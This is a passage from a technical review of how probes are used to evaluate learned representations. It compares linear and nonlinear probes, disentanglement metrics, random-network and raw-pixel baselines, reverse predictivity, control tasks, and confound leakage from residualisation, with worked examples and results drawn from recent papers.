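so the code consists of the true factors after an invertible linear map and a shift. This is linear identifiability. A perfect score from a flexible nonlinear probe implies much less, namely that the code determines the factors in some form.

If the code has more dimensions ($L$) than there are factors ($K$), a perfect linear score shows only that $K$ weighted sums of the dimensions equal the factors. The other $L - K$ directions can contain anything, including complicated functions of the same factors.

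Some identifiability theorems guarantee recovery only up to a linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves such a result for pairs of trained models. Under certain conditions, the codes of two models that fit the data equally well satisfy $c' = Ac$ for an invertible matrix $A$. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), this means a classifier or GPT-style language model, trained perfectly on infinite data, would learn the same last-layer code every time, up to an unknown linear map. But the codes of two models can match each other in this way without matching the true factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) stresses this difference and seeks guarantees that relate the code to the true factors, which is the relation a probe measures.

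Real training runs don't meet the conditions of these theorems exactly. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that practical models rarely assign identical likelihoods to the data. Researchers therefore still have to measure how close a trained encoder comes to the recovery that a theorem guarantees. If the theorem guarantees recovery up to a linear map, a linear probe is the natural test.

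### What perfect D, C, I and E scores imply

Eastwood and colleagues work out which kind of recovery follows from perfect scores in their framework. Their explicitness score E equals 1 when the simplest probe they allow, here a linear one, already does as well as any larger probe. For codes with $L = K$, the results are:

| Perfect scores | Probe | What each code dimension contains |
|---|---|---|
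| D = C = I = 1 | Linear | One factor, possibly with its sign flipped |
| D = C = I = 1 | Nonlinear | An invertible function of one factor |
| I = E = 1 | Linear as the simplest probe | A mixture of factors that an invertible linear map can undo |

The first two rows follow from D = 1 and C = 1. If D = 1, each row of the factor-code matrix has a single nonzero entry, and if C = 1, so does each column. The matrix therefore pairs every dimension with one factor. A linear probe then has the form $z_j = w c_i$, and since the framework standardises all variables to a variance of 1, $w$ must be 1 or −1. With a nonlinear probe, $z_j = f_j(c_i)$, where $f_j$ can be any invertible function.

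The nonlinear case also requires that a dimension has zero importance only if the probe ignores it. Importance measures that average over inputs may violate this condition, because a dimension's contributions can cancel out if it helps on some images and hurts on others. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE, the measure they use for MLP probes, may have this problem.

A code can meet the condition in the last row and still have the worst possible disentanglement. Take the heart's size $z_1$ and horizontal position $z_2$, both standardised, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

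$$c_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If a code mixes two factors evenly across two dimensions, a linear probe can recover both factors perfectly, but it relies equally on both dimensions for each. Informativeness (I) is therefore 1, while disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) are 0. Eastwood and colleagues tested a similar code on MPI3D, spreading all seven factors about evenly over seven dimensions. With MLP probes, informativeness was 1.0 and D was 0.13, close to its theoretical value of 0. A second code, which kept each factor in its own dimension but added noise, had lower informativeness (0.89) but much higher D (0.97).

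A high linear score is therefore not evidence of disentanglement. A low D is not evidence against a theorem that guarantees recovery up to a linear map, because the rotated code satisfies that guarantee exactly. By contrast, the code that stores the 15th power of each factor satisfies the condition in the second row of the table, but its linear $R^2$ is only 0.32.

### How $R^2$ behaves on imperfect codes

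Trained encoders rarely get perfect scores, so it matters how a metric scores codes with specific flaws. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) computed codes directly from the factors instead of training an encoder, so that any misleading score had to come from the metric. Most of their tests used five factors and 1,000 samples.

They compared the mean $R^2$ over factors with D and with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC pairs each factor with a different code dimension, choosing the pairs that give the highest average absolute correlation. It is the most common of the three in research on identifiability: of 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, 25 used MCC, nine used $R^2$ and two used the DCI scores. They judge each metric by four properties:

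| Desired property | $R^2$ | MCC | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations among the factors don't affect the score | Yes | No | Partly |
| The score is perfect if the code keeps all independently varying factors, and lower otherwise | Partly | No | Partly |
| Extra code dimensions don't affect the score | No | No | No |
| Codes unrelated to the factors score about 0 | Yes | No | Partly |

**Correlated factors.** Suppose two factors have correlation $\rho$, and the code mixes them as $c_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $c_2 = 0.5z_1 + z_2$. The correlation between each factor and its own dimension is

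$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

which is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for $\rho = 0.9$. MCC therefore rises almost to its maximum, even though the encoder mixes the factors as much as before. The linear $R^2$ is 1 at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1, because the mixing is invertible.

This holds only if the code keeps all the factors. If it drops one, a probe can partly predict the missing factor from the correlated ones that remain. With ten Gaussian factors and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, a linear probe gets an $R^2$ of 0.45 for a factor that the encoder left out. Joshi and colleagues see the same effect in their tests on dropped factors, so the "Yes" in the table's first row is too strong.

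If the factors are independent, a code that keeps only $m$ of $d$ factors gets an $R^2$ of about $m/d$, so $R^2$ correctly reflects the dropped factors. MCC stays at 1 even if the code keeps only one factor out of ten, because it averages only over the code dimensions and factors that can be paired.

A code can omit a factor without losing information if the remaining factors determine it. When the code omitted a factor that was the cube of another, $R^2$ stayed near 1, as it should. But when the omitted factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, $R^2$ fell as much as if the code had lost an independent factor.

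$R^2$ was stable when the code contained several rescaled copies of each factor, but it collapsed when the code stored each factor through an invertible nonlinear function and added dimensions that mixed several factors nonlinearly. For a purely linear mixture, D rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, even though the factors were as mixed as before.

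It is unclear whether the $R^2$ values came from a linear or a nonlinear probe. Joshi and colleagues call it a linear probe or linear regression in two places, but a nonlinear probe and "cross-validated nonlinear regression" elsewhere. The failures look like those of a linear probe. The product of two independent factors with mean zero is uncorrelated with both, so a linear probe scores 0 on it, while a flexible regression could probably learn the product from 1,000 samples. A flexible regression should also be able to undo an invertible function of a single dimension. The success with the cube doesn't rule out a linear probe, because a straight line explains 60% of the variance of a Gaussian factor's cube, and averaging this with nine perfectly predicted factors gives 0.96.

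Joshi and colleagues computed $R^2$ on held-out data, so codes of random noise, unrelated to the factors, scored near 0 for every combination of code size and sample size. When an unpenalised linear probe is scored on its own $n$ training samples, an $L$-dimensional code of Gaussian noise gets an average $R^2$ of $L/(n-1)$. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 training images, that is about 0.77.

MCC is computed without held-out data, and it reached 0.83 on noise with as many dimensions as factors and twice as many samples as dimensions. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of dimensions exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. But their approximation for the score on noise, $\sqrt{2 \ln L / n}$, gives only about 0.05 for $L = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $n = 8{,}192$ samples, the same ratio that produced 0.83, so having few samples seems to matter more than the ratio.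 Small samples also make $R^2$ unstable. For codes that store each factor through a nonlinear function, the standard deviation of $R^2$ was about 0.35 with 50 samples, and Joshi and colleagues recommend at least 500.

### High linear scores from random networks

Apart from the noise, all of these codes were functions of the factors only. The codes of large vision models have hundreds of dimensions and carry much other information, so the proof for $L = K$ doesn't apply to them. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt argue that a linear probe can succeed on a code of this size even if the encoder has learned nothing.

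Their argument uses a classical result about random features. Let each code dimension be a function $\psi_\omega(x)$ of the image with randomly drawn parameters $\omega$, such as a neuron with random weights, and let its values lie between $-B$ and $B$. Suppose that a weighted average over all such functions gives the factor exactly:

$$z_j(x) = \int v_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\,p(\omega)\,d\omega$$

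Here $p(\omega)$ is the distribution of the random parameters, and the squared weight $v_j(\omega)^2$ is at most $M^2$ on average.

A code with $L$ randomly drawn functions provides a sample from which to estimate this average:

$$\hat{z}_j(x) = \frac{v_j(\omega_1)\,\psi_{\omega_1}(x) + \dots + v_j(\omega_L)\,\psi_{\omega_L}(x)}{L}$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the code's dimensions, so a linear probe can compute it. Like any sample average, it improves with the size of the sample, and its expected squared error is at most $B^2M^2/L$. For $K$ factors, a code with

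$$L \geq \frac{K B^2 M^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

dimensions therefore allows a linear probe with a total squared error below $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ over the random draw.

The proposition puts no limit on $M$, which measures how hard it is to build the factor from the random functions. $M$ may be small for the overall brightness of an image but enormous for the position of a small object, and the position would then require far more dimensions than any real encoder has. The proposition also guarantees only that a good probe exists, and a researcher still has to find it from a limited number of images.

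Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the prediction in a simulation with two factors. A fixed random map turned the factors into 256 cosine values, and a two-layer network turned those values into a code. With untrained, random weights, the linear $R^2$ reached about 1 once the network was roughly 100 units wide. From that width on, one could not tell the random network from a trained one by this score. This case was easy because there were only two factors and the 256 cosines were already a rich set of random features.

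Larger codes also get better linear scores when the encoder is trained. Eastwood and colleagues compared autoencoders with codes of different sizes on the seven factors of MPI3D. Ten dimensions already gave an informativeness of 0.99, so larger codes could add almost no information. Codes with 100 or 500 dimensions still had a much lower loss under the simplest probe, which was linear. Eastwood and colleagues find this unsurprising because a linear probe on a larger code has more parameters. Comparing linear scores between codes of different sizes therefore partly compares the sizes of the probes.

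### Untrained encoders and raw pixels as baselines

Kutluozen and colleagues built a data set called SVG-World to see whether random features matter at realistic sizes. Each picture shows four people and two animals, and they probed 12 factors, the horizontal position and depth of each figure. Their main encoder was DINOv3-B/16, a vision model trained on unlabelled photographs, whose summary vector has 768 dimensions. Their baseline was the same network with random weights.

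The probes were ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty $\alpha \sum_i w_i^2$ on the weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the linear $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained encoder and 0.33 for the random one. The random encoder did better on the people (0.41) than on the animals (0.17), which are smaller. The trained encoder did about equally well on both.

Much of this gap came from the penalty. Random networks' features had 14 to 29 times less variance than trained networks' features, so a probe needs larger weights to produce the same output, and ridge regression penalises larger weights. The effect is the same as raising $\alpha$ by a factor of 14 to 29. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, the random encoder's score doubled to 0.66, while the trained encoder's rose only to 0.91. The gap shrank from 0.55 to 0.25, although neither code had changed. The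 random encoder still did much worse on the animals.

They also fitted linear probes to raw pixels, after shrinking each image to 32 by 32. The following linear $R^2$ values leave out categorical factors such as shape, and represent angles by their sine and cosine:

| Data set | DINOv3, trained | DINOv3, random weights | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
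| Shapes3D | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| MPI3D (real images) | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The raw pixels beat the trained encoder on three of the four data sets, and the trained encoder clearly came first only on MPI3D. The pixels have the advantage of more dimensions (3,072 against 768), but a score that an encoder could match or exceed by passing on its input is weak evidence that it has learned to represent the factors.

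Baselines are more informative when researchers report them for each factor separately. On simple drawings of a single face, the random network matched trained DINOv3 on the face's position, size and skin colour, with an $R^2$ above 0.85. On eye colour and the geometry of the eyes and mouth, it reached at most 0.23, while the trained encoder reached 0.67 to 0.99. An average over all these factors would hide how much the effect of training varied between them.

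Untrained networks also give strong linear scores in other fields. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used 32,054 molecules to probe a network that builds molecules step by step. An untrained copy of the network gave nearly the same linear scores for physical and chemical properties. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had clearly changed something that the probes did not detect. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), a study of particle-detector data, probes on randomly initialized encoders already did much better than a naive classifier. Training improved the results further, more for ResNet than for PointNet.

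If a random encoder also scores high, a linear probe can read the information from both its code and the trained encoder's. The trained encoder's score is still valid, but the random encoder's score undermines the claim that the trained encoder acquired this information, or its linear form, through training.

### Predicting the code from the factors

Kutluozen and colleagues propose additional measurements to distinguish two kinds of code that score similarly under a linear probe. In the first, the factors linearly account for most of the variation in the code. In the second, the code is a large nonlinear expansion of the image, and the factors are among many things that can be read out from it linearly.

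Their main measurement reverses the direction of the probe. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, had introduced the idea to compare artificial networks with the brains of macaque monkeys. Researchers usually predict the activity of neurons from the units of a network, and Muzellec and Kar also predicted the units from the neurons. Kutluozen and colleagues predict the code from the factors by linear regression and measure the share of the code's total variance that the prediction $\hat{c}(z)$ explains:

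$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c - \hat{c}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c - \mathbb{E}[c]\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a 768-dimensional code stores 12 independent factors in 12 of its dimensions, and the other 756 have the same variance but no linear relation to the factors. An ordinary (forward) probe, which predicts the factors from the code, gets an $R^2$ of 1, while a reverse probe, which predicts the code from the factors, gets 12/768, or about 0.016.

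In the simulation, the reverse score separated codes that the forward score could not. With a width of 1,024, all three networks had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000:

| Network | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the factors | 0.78 |
| Trained in the same way, with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.99 |

The penalty probably matters because a readout needs large weights to extract a factor from a direction in which the code hardly varies. Penalising large weights therefore leads to codes in which the factors have more variance. So even among networks trained to output the factors, the share of the code's variance that the factors account for depends on the penalty, although the penalty doesn't change the forward score.

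On SVG-World, the reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for an encoder with random weights, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio of the forward scores, with a tuned penalty, was about 1.4 to one. Changing the penalty had doubled the random encoder's forward score, but it changed the reverse scores by less than 0.005.

The low value of 0.18 is partly unavoidable, because 12 factors can only account for variation in 12 directions of the code. Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ be the variances along the code's principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which it varies most. If $r$ is the number of factors that are not linear combinations of the others, the reverse score can't exceed

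$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lambda_i}$$

In one of SVG-World's two visual styles, this ceiling was 0.61 and DINOv3's reverse score was 0.21, or 35% of the ceiling. The random network reached 5%. The five other vision transformers in the study had reverse scores between 0.17 and 0.26.

A related measurement, spectral concentration, rescales the top $r$ principal components to equal variance and computes the average share of each that is linear in the factors. DINOv3 scored 0.26 and its random version 0.03. By both measurements, training greatly increased the share of the code's variation that was linear in the factors, but most of the variation still had no linear relation to them.

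From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, the forward $R^2$ rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.26 to 0.17. This is plausible because a general-purpose encoder should represent many things besides the positions of six figures, so a low reverse score is not in itself a defect. It does show that the factors are not the main source of variation in the code, although people often assume they are when a linear probe succeeds.

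### Transfer between visual styles

SVG-World contains every layout in two styles, an underwater scene and a western one. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one style and tested them on the other, to see whether the encoder represents position in the same directions regardless of what the figures look like. They averaged DINOv3's features over image patches and subtracted each style's mean.

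Within a style, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 for the trained encoder and 0.51 for the random one. Across styles, it fell to 0.65 and 0.23. The gap between the encoders stayed at about 0.4, which Kutluozen and colleagues regard as their strongest evidence that DINOv3 learned position itself.

Correlation is a lenient measure here because it ignores errors of scale. The raw $R^2$ across styles, computed from DINOv3's summary vector, was −58.8, far worse than always predicting the mean. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's images, the $R^2$ was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. A probe that explains about 90% of the variance in one style therefore explains less than a third in another, even after this rescaling. The result also depends on the encoder. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the random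 version transferred almost as well as the trained one (correlations of 0.31 and 0.34), and for a ResNet-50, the random version transferred better than the trained one.

Scores fell far less on new combinations of familiar values. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the researchers withheld half of the joint combinations of two factors from the probe's training data. DINOv3's scores hardly changed, and on MPI3D the $R^2$ was 0.85 with or without the withheld combinations. Superposition can make linear probes fail on new combinations, but there was little reason to expect that here because these data sets have few factors and the code has 768 dimensions.

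### Limits of the reverse measurements

Both the reverse $R^2$ and spectral concentration are linear, so they penalise curved encodings just as a linear probe does. For example, a code might store the heart's rotation $\theta$ as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Predicting this code linearly from the raw angle explains only $3/\pi^2$, or about 30%, of its variance, even though the code contains only the rotation. If the researcher records the factor as a sine and cosine instead, the reverse score is 1. Low scores can therefore rule out a code that is mostly linear in the factors as recorded, but the code may still represent those factors faithfully in a nonlinear form.

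In two of six comparisons between trained and random networks on the standard benchmarks, which network scored higher depended on how the factors were encoded. On Shapes3D, the trained DINOv3 model's reverse score was 0.56 below the random network's when angles were recorded as sines and cosines, but 0.08 above it when they were recorded as plain numbers.

A network can also score high without training. On dSprites, the random DINOv3 network had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09, even though the trained one was better in the forward direction. The random network's code varied almost entirely along one or two directions. In pictures of a single object on a plain background, factors such as position and size account for much of the variation between images, so a network whose code stays close to its input gets a high reverse score. Spectral concentration can also be high without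 training. In the simulation, it reached 0.71 for a random network of width 1,024.

Finally, the reverse score depends on the scale of the code's dimensions, which linear identifiability ignores by design. In the example with 12 factors in 768 dimensions, multiplying the 12 relevant dimensions by ten raises the reverse $R^2$ from 0.016 to 0.61, although the code carries the same information and an unpenalised linear probe predicts the factors equally well. For DINOv3, standardising every dimension changed the reverse score only from 0.181 to 0.175, so the scale of individual dimensions doesn't explain its low value. However, standardising can't correct for a factor that is spread thinly over many dimensions, and a linear probe may still predict such a factor well.

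## Nonlinear probes and the objection that they do the work themselves

### What the common nonlinear probes fit well and badly

A researcher who suspects that a code stores a factor nonlinearly can replace the linear probe with a nonlinear one. Researchers use several kinds, and a code that is easy to decode with one kind can be hard to decode with another.

An MLP computes many weighted sums of the code's dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and combines the results. Its first layer can undo a linear mixture of factors, such as a 45-degree rotation of size and position. One hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but as Pimentel and colleagues point out, it may need very many hidden units.

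A decision tree splits the data repeatedly, each time by comparing one code dimension with a threshold, and predicts a constant in each resulting box. A random forest averages many such trees. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors of the sum so far. Trees use only the order of the values within a dimension, so the code that stores the 15th power of each factor is as easy for them as the factors themselves. The rotated code is harder, because a tree needs a staircase of many small splits to follow a diagonal boundary. Exclusive-or is also hard, because neither coin flip alone predicts the factor. Splitting on either one first therefore brings no gain, and in a large code the tree may well split on irrelevant dimensions instead.

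Kernel regression predicts a factor from the similarity between a new code and the training codes $c_n$:

$$f(c) = \sum_n \alpha_n \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c - c_n \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Kernel regression works well if nearby codes have similar factor values. But every dimension counts towards the distance, so many irrelevant dimensions can outweigh a few relevant ones. A single width $\sigma$ also works poorly for the 15th-power code, since most of its values are close to zero and the rest are spread out. Random Fourier features approximate kernel regression with less computation. The researcher computes $\cos(\omega_m \cdot c + b_m)$ for many randomly drawn $\omega_m$ and $b_m$, and fits a linear model to the results.

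A polynomial probe is a linear model on the code's dimensions and their products. At degree 2 it includes $c_1c_2$, so it solves exclusive-or exactly. To decode a factor from its 15th power, the probe would have to approximate the 15th root, which polynomials do poorly because the root is infinitely steep at zero.

Eastwood and colleagues ran three of these probes on the same codes: MLPs with two hidden layers, forests of 100 trees up to 32 splits deep, and up to 131,072 random Fourier features. The table gives informativeness (I) for each:

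| Code | MPI3D: MLP | MPI3D: Fourier | MPI3D: forest | Cars3D: MLP | Cars3D: Fourier | Cars3D: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet features | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
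| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The ImageNet features are the 512 outputs of a ResNet18 network trained to classify photographs. On Cars3D they score 0.88 with an MLP and 0.62 with a random forest, so a researcher who used only the forest would badly underrate them. The forest probably scores lower because the network spreads the information about each car over hundreds of dimensions. The training set has only about 69 images for each of the 183 car types, and a tree that splits them on one dimension at a time soon runs out of examples. Linear mixing alone can't explain the gap, because the forest handles the mixed factors adequately.

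The choice of probe also affects the comparison between the two VAEs. The ordinary VAE is slightly ahead on both data sets with MLPs, but the β-VAE is ahead on both with forests. The differences are small and, given the standard deviations (all below 0.05), could be due to chance. Their direction is plausible, though, because trees split along axes and the factors are better aligned with the axes of the β-VAE's code. A tree-based informativeness score may therefore partly measure disentanglement.

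Each of these scores is a lower bound on the information in the code, so the sensible estimate is the highest score that any probe achieves. For the noisy factors, three very different probes agree to within 0.01, which is good evidence that the code lacks the information they fail to recover.

### The objection from raw pixels

On Cars3D, the raw pixels beat the ImageNet features under all three probes. The main objection to flexible probes holds that this was bound to happen, given a good enough probe:

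1. The encoder computes the code from the image and nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, $I(c; z) \leq I(x; z)$.
2. As a probe's capacity and its training data grow without limit, its score approaches the total information in the code.
3. An unlimited probe therefore rates raw pixels at least as high as any encoder's code.
4. People train encoders to get something more useful than pixels. A score on which no encoder can beat the pixels can't show what the encoder contributed.

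Premise 1 is a theorem, and 3 follows from 1 and 2. On MPI3D the probes come close to the ideal in premise 2. They score between 0.96 and 0.99 on the pixels, so no encoder could raise the score by more than a few hundredths.

Pimentel and colleagues made the same argument for language. They assumed that a model such as BERT gives every sentence a different sequence of codes, so the codes determine the sentence and carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar property for GPT-style models, which read text from left to right. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions. If a model's initial parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution and it is trained with gradient descent for finitely many steps, then with probability 1 any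 two different prompts lead to different codes at the last word. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same code. They also recovered the exact prompt from the codes at all positions of a layer, by trying candidate words one position at a time until the code matched.

The theorem covers networks with random weights as well as trained ones, so total information can't distinguish a trained language model from an untrained one, or two trained models from each other. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the remaining difficulty is computing the inverse efficiently.

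Image codes have the same property in an even cruder form. dSprites contains finitely many images. If we multiply each pixel by a random weight and add up the results, then with probability 1 every distinct image gets a different total, so that single number carries all the information about the heart that the image does. But to use it, a probe would have to memorise a table of totals, which would be useless for held-out images. Premise 2 describes a limit that no experiment reaches. In practice, a probe measures the information it can learn to extract from a limited training set, and this depends on how the code arranges the information, even when the probe is very flexible.

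### When total information is the right quantity

Researchers often want to know whether the encoder has lost information, whereas premise 4 assumes they want to know what it has added. If a factor is missing from the code, no later model can recover it, and the encoder has to be retrained or enlarged. If the factor is present but encoded nonlinearly, a larger downstream model is enough. So if a flexible probe succeeds, the encoder does not need to change.

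For example, Eastwood and colleagues' autoencoders kept nearly all the information about MPI3D's factors in a ten-dimensional code, but codes with seven and five dimensions had an informativeness of only 0.92 and 0.75 under MLP probes. The pixels scored 0.99, so most of the shortfall at five dimensions can't be due to the images or the probe. Similarly, when someone wants to remove a sensitive attribute from a code, a linear probe's failure to recover it is little reassurance, because whoever receives the code can use a nonlinear model.

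*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* treats the rest of the network as a probe. Freezing the layers up to some point and retraining all later ones estimates the same mutual information as a linear probe at that point, but with more capacity. In tests on XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, retraining the later layers gave higher estimates than linear probes for recognising words and speech sounds. It also reduced the misleading peak in the middle layers. On this view, the objection that a probe "does the work itself" is misplaced, because the probe's capacity affects the accuracy of the estimate but not the quantity being estimated.

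### Control tasks and selectivity

The objection comes from research on language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe has found linguistic structure in a code or has only learned the task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the codes of ELMo, a language model whose code for a word depends on the surrounding sentence.

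Their test is a second task with meaningless answers. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the 45 real tags, and used it wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
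|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the MLP's greater capacity alone. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, hardly helped, but a smaller hidden layer did. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, getting 71% of the random tags right.

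ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on the second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly less than on the first (97.2%) and barely more than on an untrained network (96.3%). But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang explain that the first layer and the untrained network make it easier to identify the word, and the probe then assigns the word its usual part of speech.

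They didn't conclude that researchers should always use linear probes. In a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, an MLP reached 92.3% accuracy and a bilinear probe (linear in each of the two words' codes) 89.0%, although the MLP's selectivity was slightly negative. They took the difference in accuracy to suggest that the bilinear probe can't extract some syntactic information.

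### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that finds structure in the representation and one that learns the task. If probing means estimating mutual information, a probe that learns the task better gives a tighter bound, and there is nothing else to find. They add that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since much of knowing a language is memorising words.

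Another problem with attributing control accuracy to the probe alone is that the random tag is a fixed function of the word. A code that identifies the word therefore also determines the tag, and a probe that predicts the tag is using information in the code. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose probe works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score for real parts of speech. Ranked by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, though the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that codes can't contain randomly assigned labels.

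As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues measure how much more a code reveals than a simplified version of it. They compared BERT's codes with fastText vectors, which depend only on the word and not on its sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the best. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of 11 languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. If BERT's codes determine the word, they must carry at least as much information as the fastText vectors, so the best of the 50 MLPs, trained on some 38,000 words, must have missed at least 0.13 bits.

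They acknowledge that the reply also has a drawback. With perfect probes, BERT's lead over fastText would equal the information that the sentence adds to the word, so it would measure a property of Turkish or English rather than of BERT. They conclude that the field needs a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as that measure.

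Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Control tasks are most convincing when they isolate a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict from a language model's hidden state whether transplanting that state will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore use more than position, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about how much probe capacity is too much.

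### Boosted trees on codes with a factor projected out

A recent experiment seems to show a flexible probe finding information that isn't there. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied networks that predict properties of molecules, and wanted to know how much their codes reveal about a molecule's geometry beyond its chemical composition. Let $u$ be the composition, meaning the shares of five elements and the number of atoms. Steier fitted a linear regression from $u$ to each dimension of the code and subtracted the prediction:

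$$c_{\text{res}} = c - \hat{B}u$$

As a check, Steier then probed the residual $c_{\text{res}}$ for the average atomic mass, which composition determines completely. Ridge regression had an $R^2$ of about 0 for all six networks, while boosted trees had one between 0.68 and 0.95. Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for residuals.

The ridge score is 0 by construction. The average mass is a weighted sum of the element shares, and after the subtraction every dimension has zero covariance with every such sum on the training data. A linear probe must therefore fail whatever the code contained, so its failure is not evidence that the code has lost information about the composition.

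A small example shows how much can remain. Let $z$ be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the code be $(z, z^2, z^3)$. Subtracting the best linear prediction from $z$ leaves

$$\left(0,\; z^2 - z + \tfrac{1}{6},\; z^3 - 0.9z + 0.2\right)$$

Both nonzero dimensions are uncorrelated with $z$, so the linear $R^2$ is exactly 0. Yet together they determine $z$, except that 0.11 and 0.89 (rounded) give the same code. A flexible probe would correctly get an $R^2$ of practically 1. Steier gives the same explanation for the trees' success, and lists as a limitation that nonlinear functions of composition stay in the residual. The score can then fairly be called "inflated" if it is supposed to measure geometry, but the trees' success does show that the removal was incomplete.

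Another possible explanation, which Steier doesn't discuss, is that the subtraction itself may have added information to the residual. The residual is computed from the composition as well as the code, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit it to what the code contained. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) show in *Confound-leakage* that this kind of subtraction can put information into the data. When a feature and a confound are both binary, subtracting the group averages usually leaves four distinct values, and a decision tree can read the confound from tiny differences between them. In one medical data set, a tree with 117 nodes had an AUC of 0.74 before the subtraction, and a tree with five nodes had an AUC of 0.99 after it. In these tests the confound was the target itself. Steier's check is close to that case, because the average mass is a weighted sum of the quantities being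 subtracted.

Hamdan and colleagues test for leakage by shuffling each feature across examples before the subtraction. The shuffled features contain no information about the target, so any success afterwards must come from the subtraction. In a data set on bank customers, the AUC for shuffled features rose from 0.52 to 0.98 after the subtraction. Steier's 12 robustness checks don't include this test. Leftover nonlinear information probably accounts for most of the trees' success, because these networks receive the atom types as input and their codes vary continuously. However, the published results don't distinguish this explanation from leakage.

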